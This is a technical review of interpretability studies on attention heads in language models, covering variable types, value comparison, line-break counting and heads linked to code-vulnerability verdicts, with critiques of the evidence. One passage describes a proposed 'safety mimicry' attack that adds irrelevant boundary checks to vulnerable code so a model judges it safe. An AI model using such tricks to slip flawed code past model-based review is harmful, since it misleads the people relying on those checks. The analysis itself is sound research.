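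They then trained probes to read the type from the residual stream at the variable's name, one probe per language. A probe trained on one language usually worked on the others, with accuracies between 0.72 and 1.00. The table shows what happened to the probes' accuracy on their own languages when the researchers zeroed all the type heads in a model:

| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
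| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.00 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.00 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

Probes mostly lost more accuracy on languages they weren't trained on. In Pythia, the Java probe's accuracy on Python fell from 0.85 to 0.28. North and colleagues suggest that the zeroed heads carry a representation of types common to all three languages, and that the Java and Go probes could still use features specific to their own language. Llama's Go probe doesn't fit this explanation. North and colleagues also propose, only as an idea to explore, that models may internally translate other languages into something like Python.

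The experiment measured a probe's accuracy, not the model's own predictions. Zeroing heads also shifts the residual stream away from the values the probes were trained on, which could lower accuracy even if the type information survived in another form. Zeroing the same number of random heads would show how much of the drop comes from this shift, but the paper reports no such control.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, did include random heads and measured the model's output. They hid one use of a variable in real Python and JavaScript code and asked the model to fill in the name. For each head, they averaged the attention from a variable's use to its definition, then masked the eight heads with the highest averages.

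| Model and language | All heads | Without the top 8 | Without 8 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |

The chosen heads mattered more than random ones in every case. But Qwen lost only about 4 points without them, so it can usually find the right variable by other means. For Llama on Python, random heads caused more than half as much damage as the chosen ones. The results are fair evidence that the chosen heads help find variables, but poor evidence that they are solely responsible.

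A proper test of scope would need two variables with the same name. If two functions each have a parameter called `n`, a head that only matches names would attend to both, while a head that follows scope should attend only to the `n` in the current function.

The choice of programs can change which heads appear responsible for a prediction, as one small model shows. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on 17-line programs with assignments such as `b = 8` and `q = b`, ending with a request for one variable's value. The trained model was over 99.9% accurate. They changed the original number, patched one head at a time, and found that L6H5 was the main head for the first step along a chain of assignments, while L7H2, L8H3 and L9H4 handled the next two steps.

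Earlier in training, the model had learned to answer with a number from the first lines of the program, and it kept this shortcut. When the answer to a longer chain was on the first line, the model moved the number almost directly to the end of the program in an early layer. The heads that follow chains therefore became clear only after Wu and colleagues left out programs whose answer appeared in the first two lines.

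### Why a head attends where it does

None of these attention maps explains why a head picked a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a method for this called QK attribution, named after the query and key. The method works on the attention score, the dot product of a query and a key. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of interpretable features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

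$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} s_a\, t_b\,\big(d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b\big)$$

Here $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the directions of two features, $s_a$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$, and $t_b$ is the strength of feature $b$ at position $j$. The full formula also has bias terms and an error term for what the features don't capture. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to express the residual stream as a sum of a few active directions.

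In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. Several heads attended to option B. The largest terms in their attention scores paired a feature active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question with a "correct answer" feature on 1945. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer.

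Another prompt was a question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads had higher scores when the colour matched the fruit, and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

The method explains each score separately, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, because the softmax normalises across them. Researchers still have to inspect those other scores by hand. Kamath and colleagues also warn that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they studied, and they don't expect the head to have only that role elsewhere.

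### The same heads on ordinary text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) followed up this warning with HeadVis, an interactive tool from Anthropic that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. After studying several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they concluded that a head's behaviour on such text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

One of these heads was already known for measuring the width of a line of text. In the broad sample, it also had two unrelated behaviours. When the tokeniser splits a year such as 1776 into `1` and `776`, the head attends from the second piece to the first, and it often does the same for long words such as "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours. The examples suggested that the year behaviour covered 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence,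 attention was strong only up to 1986.

By contrast, the head that selects multiple-choice answers attended most strongly in examples that seemed related but included no multiple-choice questions. It appears to find and copy content that earlier layers have marked as relevant, such as an answer option, the label in a sentiment task or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general job, but they aren't fully convinced.

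Controlled prompts can also make a head's behaviour look simpler than it is. A third head seemed to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign, the head attended most from the country to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a", which a token map alone would not have shown. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

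These are a few case studies in one model, and the researchers chose heads that looked interesting, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. They are still a good reason to doubt labels based on a single template. Neither bracket study describes what L30H0 does on ordinary code or on text without brackets. The HumanEval results show only that amplifying it along with 19 other heads does little damage.

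### Replacing heads with short programs

A stricter way to test a description of a head is to write it as a program and run the program in the head's place. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, a language model used examples of a head's attention to write a Python function for predicting the attention matrix from the text alone. The researchers scored each function by its overlap with the real matrix, using the same formula that Pintore and colleagues applied to flawed lines. They then matched each head with the highest-scoring function from the whole collection. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, that function was written for a different head.

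The average overlap was 0.79 for Llama-3B. For GPT-2, the paper gives 0.69 in one place and 0.61 in another. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the heads with functions, starting with the best matches, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16% on average. Using functions from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced, so the details of the functions matter.

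However, many of the best-fitting functions mainly attend to the first token, as an attention sink does. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with functions was no better than switching them off. On multiple-choice tests, the same was true for about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. The paper concludes that its functions almost completely capture the role of 30% to 40% of heads. That therefore seems too strong, since many of those heads may contribute little to the model's output.

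The functions came from simple children's stories, so heads that specialise in code may not have shown their specialised behaviour. The method also replaces only the attention pattern and leaves $W_V$ and $W_O$ unchanged. L30H0 and L27H24 attend to much the same tokens, so one function might fit both even though the heads affect the answer differently.

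## Heads that compare values

A bounds check compares an index with a length, so a model that judges one may have to compare two values itself. An attention head could be called a "comparison head" for any of three reasons. It may attend to a comparison operator such as `<`. It may carry an operand, copying one of the two values to a position where the model can use both. Or it may compute the result, so that information about which value is larger first arises in that head.

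Computing the result of a comparison is the hardest of these tasks for a head. With fixed attention weights, a head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors it reads, which can't switch from one answer to another as `i` passes `n`. A head can therefore compare the values only through its attention weights, by matching queries with keys. Feed-forward layers don't have this restriction, because their neurons can activate only above a threshold.

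### Later years in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a number above 32. They added up the probabilities of the later years and subtracted those of the other years. Over 10,000 sentences, the difference averaged 81.7%.

They then used path patching, replacing the last two digits of the start year with 01, to find the components responsible. This gave a circuit of seven heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1) and the feed-forward layers 8 to 11. When only the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the difference was still 72.7%. When they swapped these inputs, it was −36.6%, so the model preferred years that were too early.

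The heads carry the start year. They attend to it from the end of the sentence, and their outputs raise the logit of that same year more than that of any other token. A head that had made the comparison would have raised the later years instead. Most of the feed-forward layers do exactly that:

| Feed-forward layer | What its output promotes | Drop without its direct effect | Drop without its effect through later layers |
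|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Mainly the start year | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Later years | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Later years | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the next 50 years | – | None possible |

No single neuron in layer 10 computes "greater than", but the ten most important ones add up to a rough version of it.

*Beyond Components* (2025) later split L5H5, L6H9 and L9H1 into smaller parts and found that several of these parts attend strongly to the start year. The paper calls this a "strategy for operand comparison". However, we would also expect heads that only carry the year to attend to it.

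GPT-2's task is also easier than judging `i < n`. The sentence contains only one of the two numbers, and the other is a possible answer, so the model never has to bring two operands together. The circuit also doesn't account for the direction of the comparison. When the prompt gave the year something ended and left the start year blank, GPT-2 used the same circuit and still favoured later years. A code model that worked like this would treat `<` and `>` alike.

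### Two numbers in one prompt

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with both operands in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly completed sentences like "The maximum of 99 and 61 is" for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

In one test, patching the model's representation of the first number from that prompt into a prompt with 12 and 61 made the model give 12 as the maximum. The patch carried over only the information that the first number was larger, not the value 99, so the model output the first number in the new prompt.

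Head L14H14 carries the first operand. It attends from the second number to the first whatever their values, and adds what it finds to the residual stream. The part of the residual stream that the comparison uses is then

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ rise with them, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two nearly perpendicular directions. Both numbers are now in one place, and a straight line through this plane separates the cases where the first is larger from those where the second is.

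The comparison itself happens in feed-forward layers 14 and 15, where Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 important neurons. The six in layer 14 respond only when the numbers fall in certain ranges or are close together. Those in layer 15 combine these local signals into one that indicates, over the whole range, which number is larger. Freezing the 12 neurons greatly weakened the effect of patching the two operands.

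A standard head grid might have missed L14H14. Hindupur and colleagues found that patching one head alone has almost no effect, so they tested each head while also restoring part of the residual stream.

With three numbers, a head in a later layer attends from the end of the prompt to the largest. By then, neurons have already marked each number after the first according to whether it is the largest so far, so the head's attention map can look like a comparison of the numbers even if the head doesn't do all of the comparing. It may still do part of it, since in a rising sequence both later numbers are marked as the largest so far and the head has to attend to the last one. The study doesn't establish how it selects that number.

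These patches show that the components can change the answer, but the model might work without them. The researchers also trained some of the directions to have the largest possible effect on the answer, and this can find shortcuts that the model doesn't normally use. One direction trained on 16 examples worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so the researchers used 128 instead.

### Comparing a character count with a line width

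Heads can compare quantities through their attention weights. The best evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line and has to compare it with the width of earlier lines. Some heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, attend strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full.

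For such a head, the query contains the current count $i$ and the newline's key contains the line width $w$. If each were just a number along one direction, their dot product would be proportional to $i \times w$. This grows with both numbers and has no peak near the end of the line. The model instead represents the counts along a curve in about six dimensions. A simplified version puts them on a circle, with an angle $\theta$ per character:

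$$q_i = (\cos\theta i,\ \sin\theta i), \qquad k_w = (\cos\theta(w-\varepsilon),\ \sin\theta(w-\varepsilon))$$

$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big(\theta(w-\varepsilon-i)\big)$$

The score is highest when the count is $\varepsilon$ characters short of the width. With 2° per character, a width of 50 and $\varepsilon = 5$, the score is 1 after 45 characters and 0.64 after 20.

One boundary head isn't enough to tell how much room is left. For example, one head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the distances that matter. Later components combine this estimate with the length of the next word to decide whether the word fits.

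The query and key weights of these heads are strong evidence for how they compare the two counts, because they line up the counts at an offset, while the weights of a random head in the same layer do not. The evidence that the model needs any one of these heads is weaker. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions that represent the number of characters remaining, the model mainly got worse at predicting newlines, but this ablation removes the combined result of many heads. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* studies a small model trained on the same kind of task, and reports that ablating the directions for the character count had no effect early in training and mattered only as the curve formed.

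Code symbols can also interfere with the heads that count. Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but they also attend to `@@`, which marks the start of a changed section in a file comparison. Inserting `@@` into ordinary prose drew their attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, but a few, including `}}` and `>>`, were highly disruptive.

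A head that matches two values at an offset is close to what an off-by-one check requires, because `i < n` and `i <= n` differ only when the values are equal. But line breaking gives a model many training examples that involve the same two quantities. It is unknown whether heads do anything similar with the values of program variables.

### The 9.11 and 9.8 error

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) makes the much bolder claim that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the prompt uses a "Q:" and "A:" format, but answers correctly when the question ends with "Answer:". Sandoval copied the attention in layer 10 from the correct run into the failing one, and the model gave the right answer in all 1,000 trials. The paper reports that copying any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads is enough,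 that seven are never enough, and that copying odd-numbered heads doesn't work at all.

This conclusion doesn't follow, even if the repair works as described. Both runs contain the same two numbers and differ only in format, so the heads may just be passing on information about the format. To test whether the heads compare values, an experiment would keep the format fixed and change the numbers, for example from 9.11 to 9.91.

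The 1,000 trials also amount to one observation, because the model always chose its most likely next token and so should give the same answer every time a prompt is repeated. Sandoval tried four other pairs of numbers. Three didn't cause the error, and the repair failed on the fourth, 10.9 and 10.11. The repair therefore worked on one of the two pairs that needed it, although the paper reports success on four out of five.

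The paper has other contradictions. The introduction states that the repair needs all 32 heads, but single even-numbered heads succeed 100% of the time in one result, and single heads succeed 0% of the time in another. An appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the format that works. Testing every subset of the even-numbered heads and of the odd-numbered heads 50 times, as the paper describes, would take about 6.5 million runs. Finishing them in the stated four to five hours would require more than 360 runs a second.

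The odd and even pattern is hard to believe. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, so their order makes no difference, and nothing in training would sort them by number. If 16 of the 32 heads could repair the error, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about 1 in 600 million. A mistake in how the code selects heads seems more likely. Nobody appears to have published a replication, and without one the study is poor evidence for comparison heads.

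### What exists for code

No published study appears to test whether individual heads respond to relational operators, loop limits or off-by-one errors, or whether they predict which branch of a program will run. The closest work on code supports the idea that heads carry values and feed-forward layers do much of the computing.

The best evidence for heads that carry values comes from a small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to follow chains of assignments. After other heads have followed the chain, L11H2, L11H3 and L11H7 move the value to the position where the model answers. L8H3 takes part in two steps of the chain, so the model doesn't have a separate head for each step.

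The model also keeps values and variable names in separate parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the part for values between two programs had the intended effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the part for names. This separation could let the model fetch the values of `i` and `n` before comparing them, but the programs in the study contain only assignments, so the study did not test the comparison itself.

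In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared Python loops with equivalent programs that write out every repetition. At each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they tested whether a probe could read the answer from the vector at the final position, and whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from that vector after the code had been removed from the prompt. Across all their tasks, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could produce it.

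A probe could first read the answer at similar layers for loops and written-out programs. The model's processing of the two diverged afterwards, while it was turning the answer into a form it could use. For programs with two variables, the researchers traced the difference to late feed-forward layers. They didn't test which heads, if any, handle a loop's limit.

(*Off-by-one addition*, the subject of *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), is something else. There, models learn from examples in the prompt to add 1 to every sum.)

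One difficulty is finding a model that can do the task. In *CodeSense* (2025), some open models scored below 50% on yes-or-no questions such as whether a branch would run. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) reports that success at predicting branches fell from 71.5% on simple programs to 22.9% on harder ones. The models in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) would be better subjects, because they were trained on records of running programs and the best of them correctly predicted the next line to run 99.5% of the time.

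A model may answer correctly without comparing any values. *CodeSense* gives the example of `for i in range(100)`, where a model can learn to read the number of iterations directly from the text. Loop tests therefore need bounds that the model has to compute.

### Separating the three readings with `i < n` and `i <= n`

We can use the matched pair from the worked example to test all three readings if the prompt also gives values for `i` and `n`. We could state the values, show the function, and ask whether it reads `a[i]`. When `i` and `n` are both 4, the answer is "No" for `i < n` and "Yes" for `i <= n`.

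If patching a head between these two prompts changes the answer, the head could be carrying either the operator or the result. The three patches below avoid this ambiguity. In each case, the correct answer to the receiving prompt is "No".

| Copy the head's output from | Into | The answer becomes "Yes" if the head carries |
|---|---|---|
| `i <= n`, with `i` = 7 and `n` = 4 | `i < n`, with `i` = 4 and `n` = 4 | The operator |
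| `i < n`, with `i` = 4 and `n` = 4 | `i <= n`, with `i` = 7 and `n` = 4 | The value of `i` |
| `i < n`, with `i` = 5 and `n` = 6 | `i < n`, with `i` = 7 and `n` = 4 | The result |

In the first row, a head that carries the operator makes the model evaluate 4 <= 4, which is true. If the head carries the value of `i`, the model evaluates 7 < 4, and if it carries the result, the model copies a "No". In the third row, replacing just one operand gives 5 < 4 or 7 < 6, both false, so only a head that carries the result or copies both operands should change the answer. We can rule out the second case by checking that the head's output stays much the same when the numbers change but the result doesn't.

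Other heads may carry the same information and keep the answer at "No", so measuring the change in the logit difference is also useful. A strong attention weight on `<` doesn't replace the first test, because the head might write the same thing for `<` and `<=`.

Passing the third test wouldn't show that a head computes the result, since it might copy one that earlier neurons computed. A probe on the head's inputs can't distinguish these possibilities. In Qwen, a probe could separate the two cases once both numbers were in the same place, before the neurons had compared them. A better test is to repeat the patch, but hold the earlier feed-forward layers at their "No" outputs from the point where both operands are available, and recalculate the head's output. If the answer still becomes "Yes", the head is probably making the comparison through its attention weights, as the boundary heads do.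 If it stays at "No", the head depended on those layers.

A head could pass all these tests and still not affect whether the model classifies the function as safe. That question includes no values for `i` and `n`, so there are no numbers to compare. The model only has to detect that `i <= n` allows `i` to equal `n`.

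## Heads that respond to bounds checks and other safeguards

Two studies come closest to finding heads that affect whether a model treats code as safe. The first examines a model's verdicts on C and C++ functions. It reports heads that recognise boundary checks, but its only published head ablation suggests otherwise. The second examines whether a model prefers to write a safe or a vulnerable Python program. It has better evidence that the heads it identifies affect the model's behaviour, but none of its programs has a flaw involving array bounds.

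### "Safety detector" heads in Gemma-2-2b

Al Atiiq and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable, without training the model for the task. The flaws fall into nine categories, including reads and writes outside a buffer. To rank heads, they compared attention on two groups of functions: vulnerable ones that the model classified correctly (true positives, or TP) and safe ones that it classified correctly (true negatives, or TN). A head's score is

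$$I_h = (\bar m_{TP} - \bar m_{TN}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{TN} - \bar H_{TP})$$

Here $\bar m$ is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over the functions in a group, and $\bar H$ is its average entropy, which measures how widely the attention is spread. Entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and $\ln N$ when $N$ tokens share it equally. The calculation leaves out the first token because it often acts as an attention sink.

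Suppose a head's largest weight averages 0.6 on vulnerable functions and 0.8 on safe ones, with entropies of 1.2 and 0.8. Its score is −0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4), or −0.4. A negative score therefore means that the head's attention is more concentrated on safe code. These are the five heads with the largest scores, ignoring sign:

| Head | Score | Hypothesised role |
|---|---|---|
| L5H2 | −0.49 | Recognising safety syntax |
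| L2H2 | −0.42 | Keyword-based safety checks |
| L21H5 | −0.41 | Semantic safety validation |
| L7H6 | −0.41 | Boundary conditions |
| L0H2 | −0.41 | Initial token embeddings |

Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads safety detectors. They propose that the model detects safe patterns, such as boundary checks, and classifies a function as vulnerable when it detects none.

The score can't support this because it measures how sharply a head attends, not how the head affects the verdict. A head could score −0.49 by attending sharply to a semicolon, and its output could favour "vulnerable".

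The roles are guesses, as the paper's column heading makes clear. The main evidence for them is a plot of L5H2's attention, which has sharp peaks for safe code and is nearly flat for vulnerable code. The paper doesn't name the tokens at the peaks, and it has no similar plot for L7H6, the supposed boundary-condition head.

### Function length could produce the same scores

If a head always spreads its attention evenly, whatever the code contains, and the vulnerable functions are $r$ times as long as the safe ones, its entropy is higher by $\ln r$ on vulnerable code. Its score is then about $-0.5 \ln r$, which is −0.35 for $r = 2$, −0.41 for $r = 2.3$, and −0.49 for $r = 2.7$. The top-ranked head also scores −0.49.

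Real heads concentrate their attention more than this, but length affects them too. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the inputs to a softmax stay within fixed limits, every attention weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of tokens grows. Length could also explain why all five top heads have negative scores, since longer vulnerable functions would push most heads' scores down. Al Atiiq and colleagues instead take the negative scores as evidence that the model looks for safety rather than for flaws.

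Vulnerable functions in PrimeVul are much longer than safe ones. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted PrimeVul's training functions by length into five groups of about equal size. The share of vulnerable functions rose from 0.27% in the shortest group to 9.38% in the longest (661 tokens or more). These figures imply that the longest group contains about 62% of the vulnerable functions but only 19% of the safe ones. The median vulnerable function therefore has at least 661 tokens, while the median safe one has at most 300. This difference in length alone would give the evenly spread head a score of about −0.4.

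Taking equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions doesn't fix this. In Ding and colleagues' dataset, the safe functions are the patched versions of vulnerable functions and the unchanged functions from the same commits. The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions, so patched versions can make up only about 3% of the safe group, or about seven in a random sample of 236 safe functions.

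Al Atiiq and colleagues don't report the lengths of the functions they used. Their sample may be better matched in length than the full dataset, but their activation counts suggest it isn't. They found roughly 25,000 to 220,000 non-zero activations per layer for vulnerable functions, but only 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. The model's residual stream has 2,304 numbers per position, so these counts are presumably totals over many tokens. Al Atiiq and colleagues interpret the gap as more intensive computation, but longer functions would also produce it.

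Length may also affect the verdicts. Bian and colleagues describe a ZIP parser in the SerenityOS operating system whose buffer-length check left out part of the file header. The fix corrected that check and added two more, but a CodeBERT model fine-tuned on PrimeVul gave the fixed version a higher probability of being vulnerable. The probability also rose when the researchers left the flaw in place and inserted comments as long as the fix.

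They repeated this with 133 pairs in which the fix had made the function longer. CodeBERT rated the vulnerable version as more likely to be vulnerable in only 12% of them. This rose to 83% when they padded the vulnerable version with sampled comments to match the length of the fixed one.

That model was trained on PrimeVul's labels, so it could have learned the link with length. Gemma-2-2b had no such training, and larger models may rely less on simple counts. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 counts and similar measures, such as the number of local variables. Its F1 score on PrimeVul was 20.3, compared with 20.7 for the best language model they fine-tuned. They also compared versions of each function from successive commits, and found that changes in the 23 measures explained 25% to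 42% of the variation in how three small models' predictions changed, but almost none for two models with about 7 billion parameters.

*SoK* (2025) reports that language models detect vulnerabilities better in longer functions and suggests that the extra context helps. A tendency to call long functions vulnerable could have a similar effect. It's not clear whether Gemma-2-2b has this tendency, but $I_h$ depends on length even if the model's verdicts don't.

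An easy check would be to recalculate $I_h$ on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. The fixed version is longer in 81% of the training pairs, so length would now tend to push the scores slightly above zero. A head that still had a clearly negative score would be responding to something other than length.

### The published ablations

Al Atiiq and colleagues ablated several parts of the model and tested it only on functions it had originally classified correctly. They replaced the activations of whole layers with averages, and set the chosen neurons and head to zero.

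| Ablated component | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct | All functions still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% | 76.4% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% | 75.7% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% | 48.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% | 82.3% |
| L0H2 | 61.5% | 95.1% | 85.9% |

L0H2 is the only head in the table. The paper has no ablation results for L5H2 or L7H6, the two heads its conclusions rely on most.

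When L0H2 was removed, 38.5% of the vulnerable functions lost their correct label, compared with 4.9% of the safe ones. This suggests that L0H2's output supports the label "vulnerable" more than the label "safe". If L0H2 detected safe code, removing it should make safe functions look vulnerable, while vulnerable functions, which supposedly lack the safe pattern, should keep their label.

If the head's diffuse attention on vulnerable code produced a distinctive output that later layers used as a warning, zeroing the head would remove that warning. This wouldn't support the claim of detection by absence, because the model would be detecting a signal in vulnerable code.

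General damage seems a more likely explanation. Every ablation in the table made the model worse at detecting vulnerable code than at recognizing safe code, relative to its original performance. The percentages also imply that only about 27% of the tested functions were vulnerable, and they fit a set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these are all the functions that the model originally classified correctly, it had misclassified 65% of the vulnerable functions and only 6% of the safe ones. A model so biased towards "safe" may detect the remaining vulnerable functions by a narrow margin, so almost any damage would change its prediction.

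Ablating random heads in layer 0 would test this, but the paper reports no such control, nor one that ablates 20 random neurons. Because accuracy started at 100%, the experiment also couldn't show whether any ablation corrected a mistake.

The whole-layer results don't show a specific role for L7H6 either, because they don't separate its effect from that of the rest of layer 7. They are also rather strange. With layer 11 ablated, the model misclassified 35% of the safe functions but correctly identified only 6% of the vulnerable ones. If all its other answers were "safe" or "vulnerable", the model still distinguished the two groups, but in the wrong direction, labeling safe functions vulnerable far more often than it did vulnerable ones.

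The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the model's default prediction. In one passage, the model predicts "vulnerable" unless it detects a safe pattern. In another, the default is neutral or safe, and layer 11 has to signal that there is a flaw. The ablations fit the second account much better, and it doesn't involve safety detectors.

A patching experiment also fits the second account. The researchers injected an average vector from safe functions into the model while it processed vulnerable ones. Doing this at layer 14 reversed more than 45% of the model's predictions. Pushing safe functions towards "vulnerable" took a much stronger intervention.

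Al Atiiq and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, two closely related languages and nine flaw categories. They recommend testing the heads with minimal code examples designed to activate them. They also describe a possible attack, "safety mimicry", which involves adding irrelevant boundary checks to vulnerable code to make it look safe. This would be a good test of their theory, but they didn't run it. If the theory is right, adding the check `m < n` to a function that reads `a[i]` without checking `i` should change the verdict to "safe", and ablating the right safety detector should change it back.

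### Heads that favour safe or vulnerable Python

Yan and Yao measured each head's effect directly. Their 9,342 pairs of Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a dataset called CodeSec-Pairs, cover five types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list. They zeroed one head at a time while the model scored both programs, and measured the change in the log-likelihood margin $\delta$ introduced earlier:

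$$\Delta_h = \operatorname{mean}\left(\delta_{h \leftarrow 0} - \delta\right)$$

$\delta_{h \leftarrow 0}$ is the margin with head $h$ zeroed at every position of the program being scored. If zeroing a head reduces the margin from 0.30 to 0.25, then $\Delta_h$ is −0.05, and the head had been shifting the margin toward the safe program. A positive $\Delta_h$ means that the head had been shifting it toward the vulnerable one.

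They also trained a probe on each head's output, averaged over the program's tokens, to tell safe programs from vulnerable ones. For each type of flaw, they ranked the 1,024 heads by probe accuracy and tested the top 256 by zeroing them.

The two rankings were unrelated, with correlations between −0.072 and +0.023, none of them statistically significant. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe, depending on the flaw, so a search of only the 50 heads with the best probes would have missed it every time.

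This is good evidence that a probe doesn't identify the heads that matter, but the near-zero correlations probably make that evidence look stronger than it is. Yan and Yao correlated probe rank with the signed effect. If the heads with the best probes had large effects in both directions, those effects could cancel and leave a correlation near zero. Comparing probe rank with the absolute size of the effect would avoid this.

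The order of the top 256 heads may also be partly noise. For certificate validation, 960 heads had probe accuracies of at least 65%, and the validation set contained only about 79 pairs. An accuracy of 80% on a set that size has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could easily change the order of heads with similar accuracies. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65%. The other 768 heads went untested for each flaw, so the most influential head in the model may be among them.

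### Steering the two sets of heads

Yan and Yao then changed the heads' outputs while the model wrote new programs. For each head, they subtracted its average output on vulnerable programs from its average output on safe ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the head's output. They did this separately for the heads that ranked highest by probe accuracy and for those that ranked highest by the zeroing test.

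The table shows the percentage of generated programs that CodeQL, a static analyser, flagged as vulnerable, followed by the percentage that GPT-4.1 judged to work correctly. Each type of flaw had 51 test questions, except path traversal, which had 70.

| Flaw | No steering | Heads ranked by probe | Heads ranked by zeroing | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-022) | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
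| Cross-site scripting (CWE-079) | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection (CWE-094) | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Certificate validation (CWE-295) | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

For all five flaws, steering the heads ranked by zeroing produced fewer vulnerable programs than steering those ranked by probe. The gap was largest for cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code supplied by an attacker. But for four of the five flaws, the programs produced with the zeroing-ranked heads were less likely to work. Yan and Yao combine the two measures by multiplying the correctness rate by the share of programs without a detected flaw. On that score, the probe-ranked heads did better for path traversal, code injection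 and deserialisation.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of which heads were chosen from the effect of how strongly they were steered. The researchers picked the best settings for each method using the test questions. For cross-site scripting, both methods steered 32 heads, but the steering was twice as strong for the heads ranked by zeroing. The stronger steering may explain some of the difference in that row.

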